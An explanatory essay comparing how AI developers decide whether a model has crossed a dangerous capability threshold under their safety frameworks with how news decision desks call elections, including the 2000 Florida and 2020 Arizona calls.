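# How to declare that an AI model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold

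## What a threshold call is and what depends on it

A threshold call is the decision that an AI model has, has not, or may have crossed a level of ability that its developer named in advance as dangerous. These abilities include helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and breaking into well-defended computer systems without human guidance. Developers publish policies that describe these levels, called capability thresholds, and the stronger safeguards required for a model that reaches one.

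Developers usually have to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold while the evidence is still mixed. A model in testing might solve nearly all of the short hacking exercises its developer sets, fail half of the long ones, and alarm one outside specialist but not another. The developer wrote the threshold in a sentence or two, months earlier, with no knowledge of this particular model. Someone now has to decide whether the model meets that description, and the release date may depend on the answer. A newsroom's decision desk has a similar problem when it announces the winner of an election before officials have counted every vote. The desk can eventually check its call against the full count, but nobody ever publishes a complete record of what a model could do.

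### The frameworks and their levels

Such a policy is generally called a frontier safety framework, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released the first version of its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that twelve companies had policies with some provision for accountability, and that eight of the twelve set conditions for halting development. Legislators have since drawn on the frameworks for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

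Under each framework, if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before releasing the model or developing it further. This lets a company commit to safeguards without having to predict when the dangerous ability will arrive. The drawback is that a company that never concludes its model has the ability never has to put the safeguards in place.

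OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the plainest example. Version 2, from April 2025, covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. In each area OpenAI defines two thresholds. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. For cybersecurity, a model is High if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems and with no human involved. (A second route to Critical is devising and carrying out a novel attack on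 a hardened target from a single high-level instruction.)

OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a High model, but for a Critical model it needs them during development, even if it never plans a release. Version 2 also calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level. OpenAI was applying these definitions to its model GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. That same month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way.

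Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches one could pose severe risks unless the company adds protections. Google DeepMind reserves these levels for the threats it thinks warrant the most rigorous governance, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes applying some protections before a model reaches them. Version 3.1 added another grade, Tracked Capability Levels, in some of the areas it covers.

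Anthropic has loosened the link between crossing a threshold and the protections that must follow. Under its original policy, according to GovAI, each capability level came with a required set of protections, called an "AI Safety Level", and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the next set in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4 and in effect since July 8, still names four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. For each threshold, it lists separately what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry ought to do. The industry-wide measures are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

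Crossing a threshold still creates obligations for Anthropic. Once a model crosses the research-automation threshold, for example, Anthropic must submit its risk report to an outside reviewer if the public version omits information that readers need to judge the conclusions. Anthropic once promised simply to stop. Now it must delay development as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

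### From test result to published decision

OpenAI's written procedure is the most detailed and so the easiest to follow. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on it. For each test, it has set in advance an indicative score, a result that it treats as a sign that the model may have reached a threshold. Getting a model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation, takes skill. OpenAI's testers use the most powerful settings and the best available tools. They also use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request (a helpful-only model), because a determined attacker would also look for ways around the refusals.

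Staff then compile the results and any caveats into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, or that it has not, provided the scores stayed below their cutoffs. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which might include specialists probing the model by hand, laboratory studies or outside evaluations. If the group concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, it recommends safeguards, and a second document, the Safeguards Report, sets out each way the harm could happen and the evidence that it would be prevented. The group then judges whether the remaining risk is small enough.

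All of this is advice, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision. That person also appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and can decide without waiting for the group. A committee of the Board can review the decision, and the Board can reverse it. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of the tests, its findings in each area and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. Companies usually put such material in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model.

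A dispute arose in the summer of 2026 over who does the underlying work at OpenAI. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Every three to six months, Anthropic's internal experts draft a Risk Report covering all the models it has released and some that it uses only in-house, and state whether they believe the company has crossed any of its thresholds. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final determination and inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body of trustees. Anthropic needs the approval of those two bodies only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its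 models add little to the risk that other developers' models already create. Between reports, Anthropic separately analyzes a newly released model if it is significantly more capable than its predecessors, and a new in-house model if it poses significantly greater risks. It allows itself 30 days for the in-house analysis.

Google DeepMind's chain is harder to trace. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, an internal governance body has to approve a written safety case before broad deployment. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the version's new capability levels but finds that its governance section is thin and that it relies on internal judgment with largely no outside check. The last criticism applies to some degree to all three companies, because outside evaluators may test and comment but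 each company makes the call internally.

### Three answers and two errors

A threshold call can give a model one of three statuses. "Ruled out" means the evidence is good enough to treat the model as safely below the threshold. "Crossed" means the evidence is good enough to treat it as above the threshold. "Cannot rule out" means the evidence is not good enough to do either.

The middle status is not one of the findings OpenAI's advisory group can make; the closest is a request for more research. OpenAI still used the status in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), when early results for Astra were strong, and tightened security around the model without waiting for a firmer answer. Less than four weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it changed the model's status to "crossed". Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

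When it is uncertain whether a model has crossed a threshold, its treatment depends on where the company puts the burden of proof. If the company requires extra safeguards only once someone has shown that a model crossed the threshold, it can release an uncertain model without them. If it requires them unless someone can show that the model is well below the threshold, the same model on the same evidence gets the full safeguards. Anthropic adopted the second approach in October 2024, when it began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. That case has become harder to make. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but conceded that confidently ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, so as not to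 rely entirely on that judgment.

A status describes the state of the evidence, which may not match what the model can actually do. The error is a missed crossing if a company treats a model as below a threshold that it has crossed, and a false alarm if the company treats it as above a threshold that it has not reached. "Cannot rule out" is harder to get wrong as a statement because it is a weak claim, but the company still has to decide how to handle the model in the meantime, and that decision can turn out too lax or too strict.

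The two errors harm different people. A missed crossing mostly harms outsiders, such as the patients of a hospital whose systems go down or people exposed to an engineered disease. They had no part in the decision and probably never heard of it. The developer may also suffer, through lawsuits or a break-in to its own systems, but its losses would be a small part of the total.

A false alarm burdens the developer and its customers without making anyone safer. The Astra case gives some idea of these burdens, although OpenAI concluded that the alarm there was real. OpenAI slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet the new security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The monitoring it introduced added about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to Constantin. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards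 might mistake customers' legitimate activity for misuse and delay or stop their tasks, including work unrelated to security, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The consequences also differ in how soon people notice them. Those affected by delays and blocked tasks notice within days and complain. A missed crossing can go unnoticed for months, until somebody uses the capability, and by then the harm may be irreversible. So the people who make the call face steady pressure against declaring a crossing and very little pressure to declare one.

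### Why a test score cannot settle the matter

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic relies solely on a fixed passing mark on a test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI uses indicative scores to inform a decision that also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance because it thought they might miss new risks or indicate danger too early. It now says it cannot give much advance detail on which evaluations will decide the question.

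Threshold calls are difficult partly because a threshold describes something in the world, while a test measures a proxy for it. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, compared with what that novice could have done using the tools of 2021. No company can run that comparison in full. It can ask the model to troubleshoot laboratory procedures and then infer from the answers what a real novice might achieve, but competent people can disagree at each step of that inference. They can also disagree about how much assistance is "meaningful" or, for cybersecurity, how many hardened systems count as "many".

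Test results also tend to understate what a model can do. The same model may do better later if someone prompts it more effectively or connects it to better tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not elicit its full ability, and the score alone does not show which.

Putting a number in the threshold does not remove the difficulty, as Anthropic's experience with research automation shows. One way to meet that threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double. In Anthropic's example, if models normally improve ninefold in a year, by a combined measure of computing power and efficiency, doubling the pace would produce two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). But the doubling is relative to the pace expected without much help from AI, which nobody can observe.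 It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computers, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

In August 2026 Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but noted that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward the opposite view. On November 9 Anthropic published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day, in an amendment to its share prospectus, it disclosed that the company had now met the threshold, a determination it based on its expectations for future models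 and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that the two positions are compatible, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. But no test result available in November could have produced the determination, because it chiefly concerns models that did not yet exist.

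## How election decision desks decide when to call a race

No government agency in the United States adds up the votes on election night and declares the winners, so news organizations do it. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, has called races since the mid-1800s, and thousands of outlets repeat its calls. The big television networks run their own decision desks. Voters have already settled the result when the polls close, so a desk is uncertain only because officials have not finished counting.

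In *How does AP call races?* (Meir, 2024), David Scott, who oversees the AP's elections operation, explains that the desk has to work out whether the trailing candidate can still catch up. The evidence arrives in stages over a day or more, and each stage can mislead a desk in a different way.

### The evidence, in the order it arrives

A decision desk starts with an expected result, based on pre-election polls, past elections and the number of people who have already voted. This estimate can be far off. *Evaluation of Edison/Mitofsky Election System 2004* (2005), one of the few detailed public accounts of such errors, reports that the starting estimates for 2004 missed the final margin by an average of 3.1 points in the states' presidential contests and 7.5 points in the Senate races. The review was written by Edison Media Research and Mitofsky International, the two firms that ran the system,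 which the AP and five networks shared.

Interviews with voters come next. In a traditional exit poll, interviewers stand outside randomly selected polling places and approach, for example, every fifth or ninth person who leaves, according to ABC News' *What you need to know about the Election Day Voter Poll* (2026). In 2004, interviewers phoned in their results three times, the last during the final hour of voting. Such a poll misses everyone who votes early or by mail. This became a serious gap when the share of people voting before Election Day rose from 43 percent in 2018 to 70 percent in 2020, as MPR News' *FAQ* (2024) reports.

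Voters can also refuse to answer. In 2004, supporters of the Democrat John Kerry were apparently more willing to fill in the questionnaire than supporters of George W. Bush, and the state exit polls overstated the margin in Kerry's favor by an average of 5 points. The review found no fault in the choice of polling places, but it found that the polls were less accurate where officials made interviewers stand more than 50 feet from the door.

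Once the polls close, the desk begins to receive actual votes. Some come from sample precincts, a random selection of small voting districts whose results stand in for the whole state. These counts avoid the error caused by people refusing to take part, but a few dozen precincts may still be unrepresentative. County totals follow and eventually cover everyone. But counties report at different speeds, so the early ones may not resemble the rest, and a total can be wrong, as one Florida county's was in 2000. The 2004 system computed 14 estimates for each race from these sources, alone and in combination.

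Many states count late and postal votes last, and these often favor a different candidate from the votes counted first. Democrats have lately been more likely to vote by mail, so an early Republican lead may be the first sign of a comfortable win where officials count mail ballots first, as PBS explains, but it may disappear where they count them last. The desk also has to estimate how many ballots remain, and in the tightest races the AP checks the number directly with election officials.

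### The critical value

A desk divides the leading candidate's estimated lead by the standard error of that lead, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample of precincts to another. The desk considers a call only if the result reaches a critical value. For 99.5 percent confidence, that value is 2.58. The 2004 system rounded it up to 2.6 and raised it further when it had 40 or fewer sample precincts.

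The figure comes from the normal distribution. If a race were exactly tied, random sampling would give a particular candidate a lead of 2.58 standard errors or more only 0.5 percent of the time. The test is one-sided because the desk cares only about whether the leader is really behind. The 2004 review treats this as a 99.5 percent probability that the leader has won. Strictly, that probability also depends on what the desk had good reason to expect beforehand.

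Suppose a candidate leads by 3 points with a standard error of 1. The ratio of the lead to its standard error is 3, so the race passes. If the standard error is 1.5, the ratio is only 2, and the desk has to wait even though the candidate is probably ahead.

Suppose that in the first case the survey overstates the lead by 2 points and nobody has noticed. The desk's screens show a 3-point lead and a ratio of 3, but the true lead is about 1 point and the true ratio is 1, so the race should not pass. By the review's interpretation of the ratio, the probability that the leader has won is 84 percent rather than 99.9 percent.

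Collecting more data of the same kind makes this worse. Four times as many interviews would halve the standard error to 0.5, and the screens would then show a ratio of 6. The correct ratio would be 2, which is still too low. A developer who repeats a test with poor elicitation likewise gets a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

Edison Media Research and Mitofsky International state that the critical value accounts only for sampling error, and they made it the first of several requirements for a call. Their figures for Minnesota in 2004 show why. When voting ended, the exit poll had Kerry ahead by 14.3 points with a standard error of 3.6, a ratio of about 4. He won the state by 3.5 points, which would have given a ratio of about 1 with the same standard error.

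Kerry did win Minnesota, so a call based on the exit poll would have named the right candidate. But at 4:30 that afternoon the two firms had already warned the desks to expect sizeable errors in nine states, including Minnesota, because the exit polls there disagreed with the starting estimates. The warning came from comparing two kinds of evidence that were unlikely to be wrong in the same way, and a formula for sampling error could not have produced it.

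### The votes still to come

Later in the count, the desk has few precincts left to estimate and a large, known pile of votes. It then needs to know what share of the remaining ballots the trailing candidate would have to win. If the lead is *L*, the number of votes left for the two main candidates is *R*, and the trailing candidate wins a share *s* of them, that candidate gains *sR* votes while the leader gains (1 − *s*)*R*. The difference has to make up the lead:

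*sR* − (1 − *s*)*R* = *L*, so *s* = 1/2 + *L*/(2*R*)

This share produces a tie, so the trailing candidate needs slightly more. If the lead is larger than the number of votes left, the formula gives a share above 100 percent and the race is over.

The AP's call of Arizona for Donald Trump in 2024 is an easy case. Trump led Kamala Harris by about 185,000 votes with roughly 443,000 left, according to MPR News' *Why AP called Arizona for Trump* (2024). By the formula, Harris needed 1/2 + 185,000/886,000, or about 71 percent, of the remaining votes. That share had been rising steadily because each new batch of votes gave her less than she needed.

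The formula involves no probability, but how the remaining ballots will split is uncertain, and a desk can apply the critical value to that estimate too. If the trailing candidate needs 60 percent of them and the desk expects 52 percent with a standard error of 3, the gap is 2.67 standard errors and the race passes the test. With a standard error of 4, the gap is only 2 standard errors and the race fails. The result therefore depends on whether the desk understands who cast the remaining ballots.

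### Who makes the call, and when

At the AP, a team of analysts, researchers and race callers decides when to call a race. For the most important and closely contested races, every member of the decision team has to agree. Decision Desk HQ, which sells results and race calls to news outlets and other clients, also has its own team make the calls.

The AP never calls a race before the last scheduled poll closing for that race, however lopsided it looks. ABC and NBC apply the same rule to each state, which matters in states that span two time zones. Desks can call some races as soon as the polls close, before officials have released any votes. In 2004 the shared system projected 74 of its 120 races that way. The AP does this only where one party has a history of easy wins and the AP's own survey of voters confirms that the pattern is holding (WBUR, 2024).

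The AP also ignores its rivals' calls, which "have no bearing" on its own, according to its guide to race calling, which WBUR (2024) published. It ignores candidates' claims of victory too. This policy guards against the temptation to follow rivals. In the 2006 midterms NBC made its projection at 10:57 p.m., three minutes before handing its East Coast coverage to local stations, and Pew Research Center (2006) observed that once one network projects, others quickly follow. The policy is a weaker safeguard than keeping desk staff from seeing rivals' calls, which they can still watch on television.

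Decision desks use different labels for races they are not ready to call. NBC uses "too early to call" when a candidate may have a substantial lead but has not met the statistical standard, or when there is too little data to tell. It uses "too close to call" only when it is statistically confident that the final margin will be under 5 points, according to NBC Boston's *How does NBC News project the outcomes of races?*. The AP reserves "too close to call" for a race with no clear winner even after officials have counted everything except provisional and late-arriving absentee ballots.

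AI developers have no such distinction. They use "cannot rule out" both for a model that thorough testing has placed near a threshold and for one that nobody has tested well enough. More testing of the same kind would help with the second model but might do little for the first.

### The standards and the record

The desks describe their standards of proof differently. Scott says the AP aims to be right "100% of the time" and so does not describe its calls as projections. NBC requires at least 99.5 percent confidence, and FOX 13 reported that ABC gave the same figure in 2020. Decision Desk HQ requires more than 99.9999 percent.

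Taken literally, that last figure allows fewer than one wrong call in a million. Decision Desk HQ lists four retractions in federal or statewide races since its founding, plus one in the 2025 Seattle mayoral race. Five errors would fit its standard only if it had made more than five million calls, but it describes its coverage in tens of thousands of contests. The retractions suggest that the excess errors come from wrong estimates of uncounted votes. Mail ballots reversed the result in a 2020 Missouri primary, and late returns from one county did so in a 2026 New Jersey primary. A model's confidence figure holds only if the model is right about the uncounted votes, and the figure does not include the chance that the model is wrong.

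The same list attributes six retractions since 2016 to the AP. In one of those cases, both the AP and Decision Desk HQ had called a 2018 California House race for David Valadao, who lost by 862 votes. Decision Desk HQ compiled the list and competes with the AP, so the list may be incomplete. Even so, six is a very small number for an organization that declared winners in more than 5,000 contested races in 2020 alone.

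Low error rates are less impressive than they look, because most races are easy and only the few close ones each year test a desk's standard. In 2024 the AP had nearly 2,000 uncontested races to declare alongside about 4,500 contested ones, many of which were landslides. The shared system's perfect record in 2004 is also weak evidence. If all 120 of its calls had carried exactly 99.5 percent confidence, it would still have had about a 55 percent chance of making no mistakes.

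By the November 2026 midterms, the desks had changed their sources more than their stated standards. ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN had joined Fox News in using the AP's vote count, although each network still makes its own calls, according to TheWrap's *Top News Networks Shift to AP Data for 2026, 2028 Elections* (2025). The AP and the networks also merged their two rival voter surveys into one. It interviewed about 75,000 voters by phone and online in all 50 states before the polls closed, and planned about 25,000 more interviews at polling places in 15 states, according to WGAU's *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* (2026). The phone and online interviews reach mail voters, whom an exit poll misses. However, some respondents come from a panel that recruits partly through internet advertising, so the pollsters have to correct for not having chosen them at random.

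Because the desks share data, an error in the AP's count or in the survey would now reach all of them at once. Viewers may still take agreement among several desks as independent confirmation. The networks had a similar arrangement in 2000 through a consortium called the Voter News Service, and largely failed to tell viewers about it, according to *The Voter News Service and the 2000 Election Night Calls*.

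Desks were still willing to wait on individual races. By the day after the 2026 election, they had called both chambers of Congress for the Democrats, who had enough seats without the more than 60 House races and two Senate races that remained uncalled (Williams, 2026, *Senate And House Races Still Uncalled After 2026 Midterms*).

### Arizona in 2020: right, but justified?

Fox News called Arizona for Joe Biden late on election night in 2020, and the AP followed at 2:50 a.m. Eastern time. Biden led Trump by about 130,000 votes, with about 2.6 million ballots counted, or 80 percent of the expected total, according to Lethbridge News Now's *Why AP called Arizona for Biden* (2020). The lead kept shrinking over the following days, and Biden officially won by 10,457 votes, or 0.3 percentage points.

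The late-count formula shows how close Trump came. The table combines that final margin with the leads and ballot estimates that Lethbridge News Now, WBUR's *Why AP Called Arizona For Biden* (2020) and KSL NewsRadio's *A closer look at Arizona votes* (2020) reported at the time. The percentages are approximate because they rely on estimates of the remaining ballots.

| Date | Biden's lead | Ballots left | Share Trump needed | Share Trump then won |
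|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 4 (AP's call) | 130,000 | 650,000 | 60% | 59% |
| November 5 | 68,000 | 450,000 | 58% | 56% |
| November 6 | 46,250 | 250,000 | 59% | 57% |

The AP argued that too few ballots remained for Trump to catch up. It noted that the remaining ballots included mail votes from Maricopa County, the state's largest, where Biden had done well. The AP kept watching the count and never withdrew the call, and Biden won the state.

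Trump's campaign objected that too many votes were outstanding, and critics with no stake in the result argued that last-minute mail ballots would be much more Republican than early ones. On November 6, only the AP and Fox had called the state, according to DW's *Arizona* (2020). The other networks held off for more than a week.

The AP named the right winner, although its critics were right about the late ballots. If a desk makes a call at exactly 99.5 percent confidence, the count should come this close to reversing it only about once in a hundred times. That is reason to suspect, but not proof, that the AP was more confident than its evidence allowed. An organization that calls thousands of races will nearly get a few wrong even if its confidence is well founded, and people remember Arizona because it was one of those. To judge the call, an outsider would also need to know how the AP expected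 the late ballots to split and how uncertain it was about that split.

A miscall can be a call that turns out wrong or one that the evidence did not support at the time. The AP's call of Arizona for Biden turned out right, but judging by the reasons the AP gave publicly, the evidence probably did not support it when it was made. Those reasons depended on late mail ballots being reasonably good for Biden, and Trump won them by a wide margin.

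## Why Florida was called wrongly twice in 2000

The 2000 presidential election between Al Gore, the Democratic vice president, and George W. Bush, the Republican governor of Texas, was decided by Florida. On election night the television networks projected that Gore had won the state, then retracted the call. They later projected that Bush had won Florida and with it the presidency, and retracted that call as well. These errors are unusually well documented because the networks investigated themselves and a congressional committee then questioned their executives under oath.

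### The night in order

Most of Florida's polls closed at 7 p.m. Eastern time, but those in the western panhandle, on Central time, stayed open until 8. The desks all watched data from the Voter News Service (VNS), which ABC, CBS, CNN, NBC, Fox and the AP owned jointly. VNS interviewed voters, collected vote counts and ran the projection models. At 7:50 its screen showed a ratio of 3.2 for Gore, well over the critical value of 2.6, and the word "Call", as Shepard reported in *How They Blew It* (2001). NBC had called Florida for Gore a minute earlier.

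| | Florida for Gore (p.m.) | Florida for Bush (a.m.) |
|---|---|---|
| NBC | 7:49 | 2:17 |
| CBS | 7:50 | 2:17 |
| Fox | 7:52 | 2:16 |
| VNS | 7:52 | no call |
| AP | 7:53 | no call |
| CNN | 7:55 | 2:18 |
| ABC television | 8:02 | 2:20 |

Gore's lead soon began to shrink. CBS withdrew its call at 9:54, the AP and ABC at about 10:00, and NBC and VNS at 10:16. At 9:07, more than an hour after the call, a typing error had entered the system, giving Gore 43,023 votes in Duval County instead of 4,302. Some early news reports blamed this error for the wrong call, but it came too late to have caused it. If anything, it delayed the retraction by making Gore look stronger than he was.

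By 1 a.m. it was clear that Florida would decide the presidency. At 2:10 the VNS screens showed Bush ahead by 51,433 votes with 179,713 left to count. Fox called the state for him six minutes later, and every other network did the same within another four minutes. Gore conceded. Bush's lead then shrank to 19,000 in the AP's count at 2:30, 6,000 at 3:11 and about 2,000 soon after. NBC withdrew its call at 4:00 a.m., and the other networks withdrew theirs too. Five weeks of recounts and lawsuits followed before the US Supreme Court ended the dispute. Bush's official margin was 537 votes out of almost six million.

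### The call for Gore

VNS had interviewed 4,356 voters at 45 Florida precincts, and their answers gave Gore a 6.6-point lead in a race that was really a tie. Konner's *The Case for Caution* reports that the poll was off by 16 percent in Gore's favor in one Tampa precinct. The average response rate in the state exit polls was 51 percent, down from 60 percent in 1992.

To guard against a bad exit poll, VNS compared real votes from the sample precincts, as they came in, with what voters there had told its interviewers. By 7:40 eight precincts had reported, and Gore was doing better in them than the exit poll had indicated. The comparison suggested that the poll understated his lead, which made the desks more confident that Gore would win Florida. In fact the poll overstated his lead. ABC told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's inquiry, *Election Night Coverage by the Networks* (2001),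 that the eight precincts were not typical.

The model then estimated the statewide vote from a few precincts. Roughly, it calculated how each precinct's vote had changed since an earlier election and assumed that the rest of the state had changed in the same way. For Florida it used the 1998 race for governor. VNS later found that using the 1996 presidential race would have produced an estimate too weak to support a call. Paul Biemer, a statistician at the Research Triangle Institute (RTI), a nonprofit that VNS hired to review its work, suggested running the model with several past elections to see how much the estimate changed. If it changes a lot, the true uncertainty is larger than the standard error shown on the screen.

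The remaining problem was absentee voters, whom exit polls miss. VNS had telephoned absentee voters in California, Oregon and Washington, but for Florida it relied on a rough estimate. Florida's absentee voters turned out to be much more numerous and slightly more pro-Bush than VNS had expected. The desks had known about the risk. Kenneth Goldstein, a political scientist working for ABC, recalled pre-election memos reminding analysts not to forget the absentee vote.

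Accounts differ on which error mattered most. Shepard, writing within weeks of the election, reported that the exit poll was not to blame, and cited a November memo in which Murray Edelman, the editorial director of VNS, called the absentee vote the biggest problem. But in February, Edelman told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the Florida exit poll had overstated the Democratic vote, as the later reviews also found. VNS concluded that no factor would have caused the miscall on its own. ABC thought it probably would not have made the call if any one of three errors had been avoided: the misleading check on the exit poll, the absentee estimate or the choice of past election.

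The ratio of 3.2 mostly measured sampling error, so it reflected none of this. Christopher Achen, another political scientist at ABC, had spent four days studying how VNS got a 1996 Senate race in New Hampshire wrong, and had developed a rule of thumb to avoid repeating the mistake. He estimated Gore's chance of winning Florida at about 85 percent, while the model's estimate was above 99.5 percent.

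RTI also objected that the desks applied the critical value all evening as new data arrived, because a cutoff with a 0.5 percent risk of error carries that risk each time somebody applies it. Ten independent looks at a tied race would give a particular candidate about a 5 percent chance of passing at least once. Successive looks at the same count overlap, so the real increase is smaller, but a desk that keeps checking and stops at the first pass still takes a bigger risk than its stated standard. RTI recommended sequential analysis methods, which adjust the cutoff for repeated looks.

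### The call for Bush

At about 10 p.m., election workers in Volusia County had trouble with the machine from Precinct 216 and loaded its memory card into the county's computer themselves. An error on the card gave Gore *minus* 16,022 votes and Bush 2,813, in a precinct with 585 registered voters. The real figures were 193 for Gore and 22 for Bush, according to Meyer's *Glitch led to 'Bush wins' call*, so the error shifted the margin by 19,006 votes in Bush's favor.

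County staff identified the faulty precinct at 1:24 a.m. VNS still entered the bad total at 2:08, eight minutes before Fox made its call, and Gore's count in the county fell by more than 10,000. Joe Lenski, one of the two analysts who ran the desk that CBS and CNN shared, said a drop that large needed a manager's approval at VNS. Statewide, Bush's lead on the VNS screens jumped from 29,386 to 51,433 in five minutes. The desks took this to mean the race was over, although most of the missing votes were in Democratic areas and should have been shrinking his lead.

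A VNS operator had also typed Gore's total in Brevard County 4,000 votes too low. Without these two errors, Bush's lead at 2:10 would have been about 28,400, close to the 30,000 that Warren Mitofsky, Lenski's partner, later estimated.

The number of votes left was wrong as well. VNS estimated it by assuming that the precincts still to report were the same size as the rest, a method that its director, Ted Savaglio, conceded was crude. About 359,000 votes were actually outstanding, twice the number on the screens. The late-count formula gives the effect of each mistake:

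| | Bush's lead | Votes left | Share Gore needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the screens showed it | 51,433 | 179,713 | 64% |
| Lead corrected | 30,000 | 179,713 | 58% |
| Votes left corrected | 51,433 | 359,000 | 57% |
| Both corrected | 30,000 | 359,000 | 54% |

The screens showed the share as 63 percent, probably because they allowed for votes going to minor candidates. A trailing candidate will rarely win 64 percent of the last votes in an evenly divided state. But 54 percent was quite likely when much of the remaining vote was in Broward and Palm Beach, two large Democratic counties. Gore must have won very nearly 54 percent, because the lead fell to about 2,000. Mitofsky said that the desk would never have made the call if it had known how many votes were left.

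### Why the AP waited

The AP had its own reporters in the county election offices, and their count was more up to date than VNS's. It showed Bush's lead falling from 56,486 at 1:47 a.m. to 30,513 at 2:16, while the lead on the networks' screens was jumping. Even by VNS's low estimate of the votes left to count, Gore needed only about 58 percent of them to catch Bush.

Sandy Johnson, the AP's Washington bureau chief, had the final say. She asked Will Lester, who had covered Florida elections for 11 years, whether the AP could call the race, and he said no. Newspapers on deadline were phoning to ask why the AP had no winner, and at 2:30 its chief executive phoned to ask the same question. At 2:37 the AP sent a notice that the margin was extremely narrow and the count was continuing.

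The AP relied on VNS data when it called Florida for Gore, and made the same mistake as everyone else. A few hours later, using its own figures, it correctly declined to call the state for Bush. Independent data probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because VNS also declined to call the state for Bush, even though it had produced the faulty numbers. Konner attributes VNS's decision to the errors it had noticed earlier in the evening.

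### Why the networks went wrong together

The five networks had only four decision desks, because CBS and CNN shared one, and all four depended on the same supplier. The networks ran separate exit polls until 1990, then pooled them to save money, about $9 million each over four years by one estimate Shepard cites. Philip Meyer, the journalism professor who later wrote about the Volusia error, warned in 1991 that a mistake by the pool could have "terrible consequences" because there would be no other exit poll to check it against.

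VNS had planned to feed the AP's vote count into its own system as a backup. ABC believed on election night that VNS had done so, but it had not. The networks could also have subscribed to the AP's special election wire, but none did. At 3 a.m., Lenski and Mitofsky were looking up the AP's totals on Yahoo.

It is harder to tell how much the desks copied one another. Desks that use the same data and cutoff tend to call a race at about the same time even if they never watch a rival's broadcast. Mitofsky said he would have called Florida for Bush whatever anyone else did. The evidence of outside pressure is stronger at ABC. Achen, Goldstein and a third analyst, Paul Freedman, thought it was too early to call the state for Gore, but the head of the desk made the call after the other networks had made theirs. Achen also advised against the Bush call, although he admits he did not argue hard. David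 Westin, the president of ABC News, later acknowledged that the network could have protected itself by resisting the pressure of its rivals' calls.

Before NBC called Florida for Bush, Sheldon Gawiser, who ran the desk, was on the phone with Edelman and repeatedly asked why NBC could not make the call. When Edelman gave no reason, Gawiser went ahead. He was asking for a reason not to call the state, when a desk needs a good reason to call it. The lack of an objection is a poor substitute, especially at two in the morning, when nobody has found the error yet.

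Fox's call for Bush attracted suspicion because John Ellis, the head of its decision desk, was Bush's first cousin. Ellis spoke to Bush and his brother Jeb, the governor of Florida, during the night. He had written in a 1999 newspaper column that his loyalty to Bush would keep him from writing further about politics. Democracy Now!'s *Networks Initiate Mass Probe of Election Night Gaffes* reported at the time that Fox was investigating whether Ellis had passed on confidential exit poll data. Roger Ailes, the chairman of Fox News, told the House committee that the inquiry found no evidence of this or any other breach of the rules. He added that all four members of the desk had to agree on a call, that a news executive then had to approve it, and that two of the other members were talking to Democratic sources.

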